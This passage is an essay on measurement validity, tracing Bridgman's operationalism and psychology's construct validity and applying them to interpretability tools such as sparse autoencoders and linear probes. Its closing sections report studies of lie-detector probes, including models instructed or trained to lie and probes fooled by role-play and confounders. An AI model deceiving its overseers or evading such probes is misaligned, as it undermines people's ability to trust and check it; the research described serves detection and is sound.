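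In practice, Bridgman let two procedures share a name if they gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both could be used. If a hall measures 100 metres by both ruler and light beam, and the two agree on other distances that both can reach, then both results may be called length. This rule compares different types of procedure, whereas Regnault's comparability test compared thermometers of one type. Bridgman considered agreement a practical reason to keep one name. Agreement did not prove that both procedures measured the same property, and it gave no assurance about distances that only one could reach.

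Bridgman worried most about very small scales. Physicists said that an electron was 10⁻¹³ centimetres across, a number they got by putting experimental data into the equations of electrodynamics and solving for a length. Nobody knew whether those equations held at that scale. Testing them required an independent way to measure length there, which physicists didn't have, and they couldn't use a number derived from the equations for the test. This is another instance of the coordination problem. Chang reads Bridgman's complaint as one about lost tests, because each quantity that scientists can no longer measure independently leaves fewer relations for an experiment to contradict.

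### Hunger in rats

Psychologists took up the idea more eagerly than physicists did. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. Anyone can measure that with a clock, and two laboratories that test their rats after 24 hours without food have treated them alike in at least one respect. Tolman did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he wanted something related to the feeling that he could control in an experiment.

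If hunger is defined as the time since a rat last ate, a sick rat with no appetite is exactly as hungry as a healthy one fed at the same time. If hunger is instead defined as the amount a rat eats when offered food, the sick rat is not hungry at all. On the strict view that each measuring procedure defines its own concept, these are two concepts, hunger-1 and hunger-2, and neither definition is mistaken. Most people would rather say that time since feeding is a good guide to hunger in healthy rats and a poor one in sick rats, but that requires a concept of hunger broader than time since feeding.

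Bridgman later retreated from the strict view. In 1938 he admitted that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and in 1953 he told a symposium on operationalism that he had created a Frankenstein. B. F. Skinner, a behaviourist sympathetic to operational analysis, wrote in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* that equating meanings with operations could not be taken literally.

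### Three objections

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out in 1972 that if a procedure defines its concept, it is automatically valid, so its validity cannot be questioned. No thermometer could be more accurate than another, either. Regnault's mercury thermometers disagreed, but each would be measuring its own quantity without error. A strict operationalist can still ask about precision, which is whether a procedure gives the same result twice. Accuracy is closeness to the right value, so it requires a right value that the procedure does not set.

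Josiah Wedgwood's clay thermometer shows where such a standard can come from when there is no better instrument. His scale started at red heat, above the boiling point of mercury, so no trusted thermometer overlapped with it. People were still sure that it concerned temperature, though a strict operationalist would have treated it as a separate quantity. The chemist John Frederic Daniell could even tell that some of the numbers were wrong. Wedgwood's figures put the melting point of silver at four and a half times a full red heat, but chemists who used silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, with far too little extra fuel or draught to account for that difference. As Chang notes, heating something on a fire is also an operation, though it measures nothing. Operations like this gave "temperature" enough meaning for Daniell to recognize that the instrument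 was faulty, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a concept's meaning consists only of its measuring procedures.

Carl Hempel objected that if each measuring procedure defined its own concept, concepts would multiply without end. *Operationism again*, a reply to a later defence of Bridgman, argues that in the extreme case a second ruler, a second person, or the same person with the same ruler on another day would each be a new operation and so define a new length. Anyone who talks of measuring the same length twice is already treating length as something separate from the measuring.

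The overlap rule stops most of this multiplication, since rulers generally agree. But it does not answer Hempel's further point that scientists revise their measuring procedures to get a simple system of laws. Joule and Thomson corrected the air thermometer in this way, and there would have been nothing to correct if it had defined temperature. Bridgman's best answer was that scientists should demonstrate that different procedures measure one concept, not assume it. That is sound advice, but one can follow it without believing that procedures define concepts.

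The last objection is that science needs concepts nobody can measure directly. Einstein told Bridgman that a physical theory does not need a separate test for each of its statements. Bridgman had granted much of this in 1927. His example was the stress inside a solid body, which physicists infer because they cannot measure it directly. He accepted such concepts if the theory was connected to measurement at some point. He suggested that calling an unseen thing real means that several physically distinct operations lead to it. By this standard stress was real and the electric field was not, because the field could be detected only through the forces and charges used to define it.

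### Definitions for the time being

The philosopher and historian Uljana Feest argues that the psychologists were never as strict as their slogans suggested. In a passage quoted by Chang, she says they were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage" of a word by saying which observations they would take as signs of the thing. Tolman used the clock as a sign of hunger, and he could have replaced it with a better sign. In *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, an interview with Sutton (2025), Feest gives the example of implicit memory, which researchers first identified as the kind of memory that priming tests reveal. In such a test, people who have recently seen a word complete it from fragments more readily, even if they do not remember seeing it. The test let researchers start studying implicit memory before they understood it.

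This reading avoids Gillies's objection by dropping the claim that the test defines the concept. But it leaves open whether priming tests measure a kind of memory, and researchers may not know. The philosopher Elina Vessonen therefore defends a more moderate operationalism, in which scientists should sometimes let a test define a concept for now, out of caution. For example, an early intelligence researcher might have had no idea what made people do well on a set of puzzles and vocabulary questions. By defining intelligence as the score on that test, the researcher would have claimed no more than they knew.

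The definition isn't arbitrary if the defined concept stays close enough to the ordinary one to justify sharing its name, and if it supports useful generalisations or is revised when it doesn't. Vessonen also wants researchers to name the test in the claim, as in "well-being, as measured by this questionnaire, rises with income", so that readers know a different questionnaire might give a different answer. The moderate version seems defensible, but only while people remember that qualification. Intelligence is much more interesting than a score on a particular test, and it is easy to define it as the score and then draw conclusions about intelligence in the ordinary sense.

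### "A feature is what an SAE finds"

In interpretability, the closest parallel to Tolman's clock is the habit of calling whatever a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a "feature". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, for example, uses "feature directions" to mean the SAE's decoder weights, the numbers that turn its latents back into activations.

The definition has advantages. Another group that uses the same network, layer, training text, dictionary size and random seed should get the same list. Both groups can then study when a latent is active without first agreeing on what networks represent. That may be enough for a first survey of a model's contents.

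The drawback of the operational definition is that an SAE cannot be wrong about which features the network has. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which only the SAEs trained on chat transcripts had good latents for refusal. The definition rules out the natural conclusion that the SAEs trained on general text missed something, because it makes refusal a feature only relative to the SAEs trained on chat transcripts. An SAE can still fail in other ways, such as by reconstructing the activations inaccurately, and a researcher can still mislabel a latent, for example by calling it "coffee" when it is also active on coffins.

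Hempel's objection applies too. Three training texts, four dictionary sizes and five random seeds give 60 concepts of "feature" for a single layer. The number of features in the network also depends largely on how many latents the researcher allowed.

Bridgman's point about the electron may be the most damaging. If features are defined as SAE latents, the claim that few features are active at a time mostly describes SAE training, which favours using few latents. To find out whether the network itself works that way, researchers need a method of identifying its features that does not assume few are active at a time.

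Bridgman's overlap rule is more useful here than his definition, and it is unusually easy to apply to a network. *Operational equivalence and causal structure* (2025) describes how to check in classical physics whether two procedures measure the same thing, by preparing a system in the same state twice, measuring it a different way each time, and comparing the results. This is difficult in quantum physics, where some pairs of measurements cannot be performed together. Researchers can recreate a network's state by rerunning the same input, so they can compare two dictionaries, or a latent and a probe, on as many passages as they like.

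When the readings differ, it is harder to know what to conclude. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) draws on a tradition that treats systematic disagreement between acceptable procedures as a sign that measurement has failed. A strict operationalist would say that the procedures measure two different concepts. Each view is sometimes right. The best direction for detecting truth can differ from the best direction for changing whether the model treats a statement as true, and giving the two separate names would prevent confusion. In the refusal case, one set of SAEs seems to have missed something. A researcher could check by removing the chat-trained SAE's refusal direction from the network and seeing whether the model stops refusing. Like the melting of silver, which did not depend on Wedgwood's clay, that result would not depend on whether the other SAEs had found the direction.

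Agreement between two measurements is also evidence only for the settings in which someone has checked it. Suppose a probe and a latent agree about lying in short factual statements, and a developer then uses one of them to look for deception in a week of work by an AI agent. The original procedure compared the reading with statements of known truth, which may no longer be possible. Bridgman would have wanted a new name for the concept in this setting, or at least new evidence.

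### Two recent definitions

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from something close to operationalism. Perrier defines an "AI observable" as a measurable function

φ: (Ω, F) → (ℝ, B(ℝ))

Here Ω is the set of all possible states of the system, and φ gives each state a number. F lists the sets of states that measurement can tell apart, and B(ℝ) does the same for sets of numbers. The function φ is measurable if, for every set in B(ℝ), the states that φ maps into it form a set in F. For φ to be measurable when it is the strength of a latent, for instance, measurement must be able to separate the states where that strength exceeds 5 from the rest.

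This demand has some force against words like "understanding", which people often use with no function in mind. It does little to pick out features, because a latent's strength meets it but so does the sum of any two neurons' activations. Perrier's more useful suggestion for SAEs is to state which changes of scale preserve a reading's meaning. Doubling a latent's strength and halving the length of its direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so comparing the strengths of two latents means little until researchers fix a convention for the lengths.

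Perrier goes beyond the measuring procedure and adopts "methodological realism", the working hypothesis that AI systems have stable hidden attributes. Consistent and predictive measurements count as evidence for these attributes. On this view, an observable can be well defined and still track nothing of interest.

Barez and colleagues depart further from Bridgman. They define a feature as a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, without naming a particular tool, and they call existing methods "operational approximations" shaped by the methods' own assumptions. An SAE can therefore extract latents that are not features. For example, a latent that is active at every mention of coffee is not a feature of coffee if changing it never affects what the model does with coffee. Yet Barez and colleagues still use the older sense of "feature" when they write that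 many features extracted by SAEs may be non-causal, since their own definition requires a feature to have a causal effect.

Their two conditions require two kinds of operation, reading the network and intervening on it, to lead to the same structure. This resembles Bridgman's requirement for stress in a solid. Researchers must still decide what other evidence should count for or against a proposed feature. Psychologists took up this question in the 1950s under the name of construct validity.

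## Psychological tests: construct validity and its critics

An employer can check a test of manual skill by seeing how well the people who passed it do the job. Psychologists call such an outside standard a criterion. A test of anxiety or intelligence has no adequate criterion, because nobody can observe either one directly. A researcher can compare a new intelligence test with school marks, teachers' opinions or an older test, but none of these is intelligence itself, and each would also need checking.

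Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave an example of how weak a supposed criterion can be. Suppose a psychologist thinks that patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid anyway, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously better evidence of rigidity than counting dots.

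A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" while working from 1950 to 1954 on what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers infer from observations. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of that construct.

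### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, which together form what they called a nomological network. These laws can be rough statistical tendencies. Some connect one construct to another, and others connect constructs to observable things, such as sweating. At least some of the laws must involve observations for the construct to have a place in science.

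Their main example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relation.) That correlation is enough to use X to predict sweating, but it does not show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition. Suppose X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt someone's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Suppose too that X is almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. A theory of anxiety can account for this whole pattern, though no single result is the criterion for anxiety.

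A network can also justify connecting procedures that never overlap, which Bridgman's overlap rule could not. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room in completely different ways, but they call both "temperature" because theory treats them as the same quantity.

A new construct has few connections, and its meaning changes as researchers add more. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who builds an intelligence test from seven tasks. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities correlate with one another, but reaction time and two other tasks do not, so the researcher redefines intelligence as skill with words. Then a puzzle with patterned blocks, explained in mime, turns out to correlate with the first four tasks, and the researcher has to change the definition again. These successive revisions are an example of Chang's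 epistemic iteration in psychology.

People who hold different networks cannot validate a test together. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Interpretability researchers who use "feature" in different senses have the same problem.

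A high correlation supports a test's validity only if the theory predicts one. Children's scores on intelligence tests should rise with age, but Cronbach and Meehl would distrust a question that correlated with age at 0.95, since children of the same age differ in intelligence. They also doubted that construct validity could usually be expressed as a single number, and suggested estimating bounds on the share of a test's reliable variation that is due to the construct. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. If a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a practical problem that calls for creativity, perhaps at least 36% of that variation is due to creativity. The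 share due to creativity is then between 36% and 84%.

### When a prediction fails

Cronbach and Meehl gave three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory that produced the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was poor. If the procedure has a specific fault, the researcher should correct it and repeat the experiment. Otherwise, the choice between the test and the theory depends on the other evidence for each. When many varied results support the theory, the researcher should give up the claim that the test measures the construct. An equally strong record for the test can justify changing the theory.

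Most cases in psychology fell in between. Psychoanalysts of the time linked paranoia to homosexuality, and some psychologists thought they could detect homosexuality from what people saw in inkblots. If paranoid patients showed no more of these signs than other people, either the inkblot test or the theory could be at fault, and the result alone could not show which. Cronbach and Meehl called the decision a gamble about where to invest effort. But they required anyone who changed the test or the theory to collect fresh data before trusting the new version, because otherwise a researcher could explain away every failure.

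The same choice comes up in interpretability. Suppose an SAE has a latent that seems to track formal writing, but when a researcher increases its strength, the model's output becomes no more formal. The latent may not track formality. Or the model may recognise formality with one internal state and produce it with another, in which case the theory behind the prediction was wrong. The intervention may also have been too weak, which the researcher can check by trying a range of strengths. To choose between the first two explanations, the researcher needs other evidence, such as whether the latent stays inactive on informal passages about the same topics.

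### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, wanted researchers to check their measures before using them to test theories. They asked for convergent evidence, which shows that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant evidence, which shows that measures of different traits do not agree too closely. Any score reflects both the trait and the method, so separating their effects requires at least two traits and two methods.

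Campbell and Fiske regarded reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Reliability is agreement between methods as similar as possible, like Regnault's two air thermometers, and validity is agreement between methods as different as possible, like Pouillet's electrical and alcohol thermometers at the freezing point of mercury.

Psychologists' measures did badly by this standard. In a 1937 study of drives in rats, hunger measured in an obstruction box correlated at 0.48 with hunger measured on an activity wheel. But hunger and *thirst* measured on the wheel correlated at 0.87, about as high as the correlation between repeated tests of either drive on the wheel. The wheel scores apparently reflected mostly the wheel itself, or how much each rat liked to run. Campbell and Fiske found some of their best results in ratings that trainee clinical psychologists received from themselves, their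 teammates and the staff. For assertiveness, the three kinds of rating correlated with one another at 0.46 to 0.71.

### A worked matrix: French and formality

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher collects 1,000 passages, half in French and half in English, with equal amounts of formal and informal writing in each language. The researcher takes four readings of every passage at one layer of a model: the scores of a probe for French and a probe for formality, and the strengths of two SAE latents labelled "French" and "formal". Retrained versions of each tool agree with the original at about 0.90. The four readings give six pairwise correlations.

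| Pair of readings | In common | Sound tools | Shared-method artefact | Confounded passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French probe, French latent | concept | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Formality probe, formal latent | concept | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| French probe, formality probe | method | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| French latent, formal latent | method | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| French probe, formal latent | neither | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
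| Formality probe, French latent | neither | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

If the tools are sound, the first two correlations must be high, because each pair measures one concept in two ways. The other four must be low, because the language of these passages gives no information about their formality. Campbell and Fiske also required each same-concept correlation to exceed every other correlation involving either of its two readings, as 0.75 and 0.60 both do here. Their last requirement was that the concepts relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used, but this test is informative only with at least three concepts.

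In the artefact column, the two probes agree with each other far better than either agrees with the latent for its own concept. This could happen if the researcher trained both probes on a collection in which the French passages were legal documents and the English ones chat messages, so that both learned much the same mixture. The two latents might mostly follow passage length. The French probe agrees nearly as well with the "formal" latent as with the "French" one, so little of that agreement has to do with French. Someone who saw only the 0.35 and the 0.30 would miss this and might report modest support for both concepts.

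This mistake is easy to make with real data. In a study of attitudes to authority that Campbell and Fiske describe, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated at 0.64 when both were measured by interview, which seems to show a general attitude to authority. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08. Even the interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss did not agree with each other (−0.10).

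In the last column, the tools may be fine but the test passages are flawed. If all the French comes from parliamentary records and all the English from chat logs, language and formality vary together and every correlation is high. The researcher needs French chat and English legislation to find out whether the tools can distinguish language from formality.

Even the good column is limited evidence, because a linear probe and a latent both use a direction in the same activations. Translating each passage or intervening on the model would be a more independent check. Discriminant evidence also covers only the concepts in the matrix. These results show that the "French" latent does not track formality, but it could still track accented letters or Romance languages in general. Testing for that would require Spanish or Italian passages.

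Campbell and Fiske suggested that when two methods fail to converge, it may be that neither measures the trait, that only one does, or that there is no single trait to measure.

### Borsboom's causal definition

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise. They reject the idea that a network of correlations makes a test valid, and argue that validation research should study how the attribute affects the score, not how the attribute relates to others.

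*The end of construct validity* supports this view with the case of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measures of phlogiston were valid in the seventeenth century and became invalid when the theory collapsed. On the causal definition they were never valid, because phlogiston did not exist. This seems more natural, but chemists who still believed in phlogiston could not have used the causal definition to discover their mistake.

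For the SAE latent labelled "formal", the definition is fairly easy to apply if the attribute is the formality of the *text*. Passages differ in formality, and a researcher can rewrite one in a different style and see whether the reading changes. The definition is much harder to apply if the attribute is supposed to be a variable that the *network* uses. The SAE calculates the latent's strength from the activations, so pushing them far enough in the right direction always changes the reading, even in a network with random weights. The causal condition therefore excludes almost nothing, and validity depends on whether the direction is a real attribute of the network, which researchers disagree about.

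The definition is still useful because it makes researchers state which attribute they mean and admit that they are claiming it exists. They still need the evidence that Cronbach and Meehl asked for, since a network of confirmed predictions is one of the main grounds for believing that an unobservable attribute exists.

Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, uses a weaker version of the causal condition, requiring only that a valid measure have some causal link from the target to the reading, and argues that many psychological measures fail even this. For example, psychiatrists treat "impaired concentration" as one symptom, but patients use the term for a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic. If these are separate things with separate causes and effects, no single state of impaired concentration produces the answers on a questionnaire.

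Statistics cannot easily settle how many things a set of tests measures. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables that could account for many correlations. It provided early evidence for general intelligence, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But a model in which several separate abilities strengthen one another as a child grows up seems to explain the same correlations at least as well. Similarly, a latent labelled "formal" might respond to legal vocabulary, long sentences and polite forms of address, which the language model may handle separately. Eronen still thinks psychological measures can be useful, though not in the way measurements in physics are.

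### Validation without theory

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, accept Cronbach and Meehl's approach in principle and compare it to the way scientists refined temperature. But they object that in practice researchers measuring well-being check a few correlations and leave out the theory. For example, the makers of a popular five-question scale of life satisfaction cited as evidence for it a correlation of 0.43 between the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois and ratings from a long interview. Nearly everything correlates with well-being to some extent, so this is an easy test to pass. Two scales could show "plausible" correlations with money, health and friendship even if one implied that money matters more than friendship and the other implied the reverse.

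Statistics can also determine what a scale contains. PANAS, a widely used mood questionnaire, began as a long list of English mood words that factor analysis reduced to 20. The final list includes "alert" and "attentive" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety. An SAE dictionary has a similar origin, because training produces its latents without a theory of what is important to the model.

Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to explain why the thing they measure matters for well-being, and to count it against a measure if no theory of well-being treats that thing as important. They admit that this asks a lot of scientists, and philosophers disagree about what matters for well-being.

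The routine statistics may be even weaker than this criticism implies. *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined* (2024) lists the "classic trinity" of checks as factor analysis, correlations with other measures, and Cronbach's alpha, a score for how closely the answers to a test's questions correlate with one another. It discusses experiments in which Andrew Maul gave people survey questions he had deliberately made impossible to interpret, and the usual checks still gave favourable-looking results. The paper calls these cases extreme but illuminating, and doubts that validation in general should consist of attempts to refute a hypothesis. For interpretability, Maul's experiments suggest running a tool where its target is absent to see what score it gets.

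Defenders of construct validation reply that the problem is how researchers apply it. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, says that few researchers test nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. He calls for stricter tests along the lines Cronbach and Meehl proposed. Gregory Smith, in *On construct validity*, points to clinical psychology, where researchers have used more theory since 1955 and now distinguish between related constructs they used to treat as one.

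### Whether the numbers mean anything

The psychologist Joel Michell objects that researchers have never shown that attributes like intelligence are quantities. Length is clearly a quantity, because laying two rods end to end gives a length equal to their sum, but nobody can join two anxieties like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, doubts that such ratings even have an order. Questionnaires often code "strongly disagree" as 1 and "neither agree nor disagree" as 3, but someone who chooses "neither agree nor disagree" may have no opinion or may think the question does not apply.

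One reply is that many uses do not need a quantity. A tool that sorts passages into French and English only has to get the classes right. The worked matrix used ordinary correlations, which treat equal differences in a reading as equally meaningful, but a researcher could compare rank orders instead. Michell's objection matters more for a claim such as "this passage activates the concept twice as strongly". An activation is a number, but that does not show that formality comes in amounts that can double.

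Kellen and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology*, argue that the coordination problem severely limits what psychologists can claim, because they cannot determine from data alone how an observed score depends on the hidden quantity. Suppose that after a delay, young people's scores on a memory test fall from 90% to 80%, and older people's from 60% to 45%. If each percentage point stands for the same amount of memory, the older group forgot more. If memory instead follows the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, the younger group forgot more, because its odds fell by a factor of 2.25 and the older group's by about 1.83. Some conclusions hold on every scale that preserves the order of scores. For example, if the younger group had started above the older one and ended below it, the two would have changed places on all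 such scales.

Luchetti (2024) is more hopeful in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*. Luchetti describes how Gustav Fechner set out in the nineteenth century to measure sensation by relating it to physical stimuli, assuming that people's bodies work in much the same way. Fechner could not test that assumption independently, but Luchetti regards his work as a successful first step in a long process of correction. Intelligence and memory are harder to measure, partly because they involve several abilities at once. Psychologists also cannot all inspect the same inner state the way two physicists can read the same thermometer. Interpretability researchers can inspect the same activations, although they may not agree on what the activations represent.

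### Concepts that need several measures

Some concepts may never reduce to one attribute. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt call these "Ballung" concepts, a term they take from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who used the German word for a cluster. The things that fall under such a concept resemble one another in overlapping ways but share no single defining property. Poverty, for example, involves income, housing, health and exclusion from ordinary social life, and a family can be badly off in some of these respects but not others. A researcher can choose one precise version for a particular purpose, such as income below a set line, or report several measures side by side. A single score for poverty as a whole would hide these differences.

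"Feature" looks like a Ballung concept, a cluster of characteristics that often occur together but need not. A structure in a network may predict a property of the input, affect the output, reappear when researchers retrain the SAE, and have a meaning that people can recognise. Reporting the results for all four would tell readers more than only stating whether the structure is a feature.

But researchers can then defend any failed measure by saying that it found another part of the cluster. A "formal" latent that disagrees with every other measure of formality might capture a neglected aspect of it, or nothing. Campbell and Fiske's requirements still apply to each part. For example, someone who claims that the latent measures politeness should be able to find a second method of measuring politeness that gives similar results, and show that both differ from measures of sentence length.

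### Construct validity in machine learning

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these ideas into the debate on fair algorithms with *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). A system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for example, measures something nobody can observe directly. It often relies on arrest records, which also depend on where the police patrol. Jacobs and Wallach argued that many harms come from a mismatch between the construct and how a system measures it, and proposed checking such systems for reliability and several kinds of validity, including convergent and discriminant.

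*What Do Learned Models Measure?* gives part of this a formal definition. If a trained model serves as a measuring instrument, its readings should not depend on which of several equally acceptable training runs produced it. The definition calls the measurement stable if, for any two acceptable versions m₁ and m₂, any observation o and any context c in which the target quantity keeps its meaning,

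m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

where ≈ allows for harmless changes of scale, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. This differs from the usual test of robustness, which takes one trained model and varies its input. Two models can be equally accurate on average and still fail, for instance if one reads higher than the other only in hot weather.

Stability is close to Regnault's comparability, and it is a useful requirement for probes and SAEs, which are also produced by training. It requires that measurements agree, but not that they distinguish one concept from another. Five formality probes trained with different random seeds could agree almost perfectly because all five respond to passage length.

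## Linear probes: what it takes to show that a network represents something

A linear probe takes the activation vector h from one layer of a network and computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

A is a table of weights with one row for each possible label. Each row gives a weighted sum of the activations h, b adds a constant to each sum, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two labels, such as "true" and "false", a single sum is enough, and the probability of "true" rises with w·h + b, where w is the probe's direction. Training changes only the probe, not the network.

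If a linear probe correctly classifies 95% of new statements as true or false, the activations contain information that a weighted sum can use to separate most of the true statements in that collection from the false ones. This can happen even if the network doesn't represent truth. The probe may have memorised something about the words, or the true statements may differ from the false ones in some other way. The network may also carry the information without using it.

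### Random labels as a chance baseline

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) looked for memorisation in probes of the language model ELMo. The probes had to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Hewitt and Liang then created a control task, in which they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

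| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost identically on real tags. But the large multilayer probe does nearly as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe does slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

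The control task gives a chance baseline for this type of probe with this much training data. For the linear probe, that baseline is 71%. It is a better comparison for the probe's 97% accuracy than the roughly 2% expected from guessing among 45 tags, because guessing involves no training. Andrew Maul's uninterpretable survey questions provided the same kind of baseline for psychologists' statistics.

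The random-tag baseline also depends on the network. ELMo's first layer beat its second on real tags, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0. Both layers were tested with the same probe, so the first must have made it easier to identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) therefore disputes the assumption that success on random tags reflects only the probe. Its own probing method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task itself. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so a lookup table is the ideal solution to the control task but not to the real one.

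A better control removes the target but keeps the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so position remains as informative as before and nothing else helps predict the label. The paper scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 for guessing). All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

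### Truth and the word "not"

Random labels do not help with the second problem, that another property may be correlated with the target. Truth probes have had this problem from the start. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe, a small multilayer network, and applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30b. After training on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, the probe correctly classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts, a subject new to it. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of these statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 52.6%. About half the negated scientific statements were true, so guessing would have given about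 50%.

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored around 17%, because it would have misclassified the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The actual probe responded to negation, but not by reversing its answer. It had evidently learned something that matched truth only in sentences like those it was trained on.

Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have fit the original data equally well, such as "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". More varied sentences can exclude some of these. Excluding all of them is difficult because researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and most of those truths are also widely believed. A lie detector would be most useful on statements that nobody can label.

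Another method, by Burns and colleagues, avoids labels. It takes a statement and its negation, lets p₊ and p₋ be the probabilities the probe gives them, and trains the probe to minimise

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. On LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann got the sum of the two terms close to zero, but accuracy was only 50 to 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average probability was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect the negation, which is enough to make both terms nearly zero.

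Later probes handle negation much better. One from 2024, called TTPD, models the effects of truth and negation separately and keeps only the truth part. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, reproduced it on Google's Gemma-2-9B and got an AUROC of 0.98 on mixed affirmative and negated statements, even though they had told the model to answer deceptively. But a probe that handles negation may still fail on other tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the directions separating a model's correct answers from its mistakes differ from task to task and do not transfer.

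Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in character as, for example, a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed both answers after the same instruction to play the character, so that probes could not use the instruction to identify the false answer. Many of the eight linear probes they took from earlier work failed this test.

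To find out what the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the false one, "[11]", follows it. In the other two sets, truth conflicts with how likely the model is to produce an answer and with what the character privately believes. Each of the eight probes failed on at least one set. Such tests provide the discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske asked for, which the probes had mostly lacked. A new linear probe, whose training data included true answers that broke instructions, passed all three. This result is encouraging, but the probe's designers also chose the three confounders, and there may be others.

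*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie, after checking the models' written reasoning to confirm that they believed the opposite of what they said. Two probes had detected instructed lies better in more capable models, but they did much worse on these trained-in lies. A separate model that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the check had favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

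### Reasoning or task format

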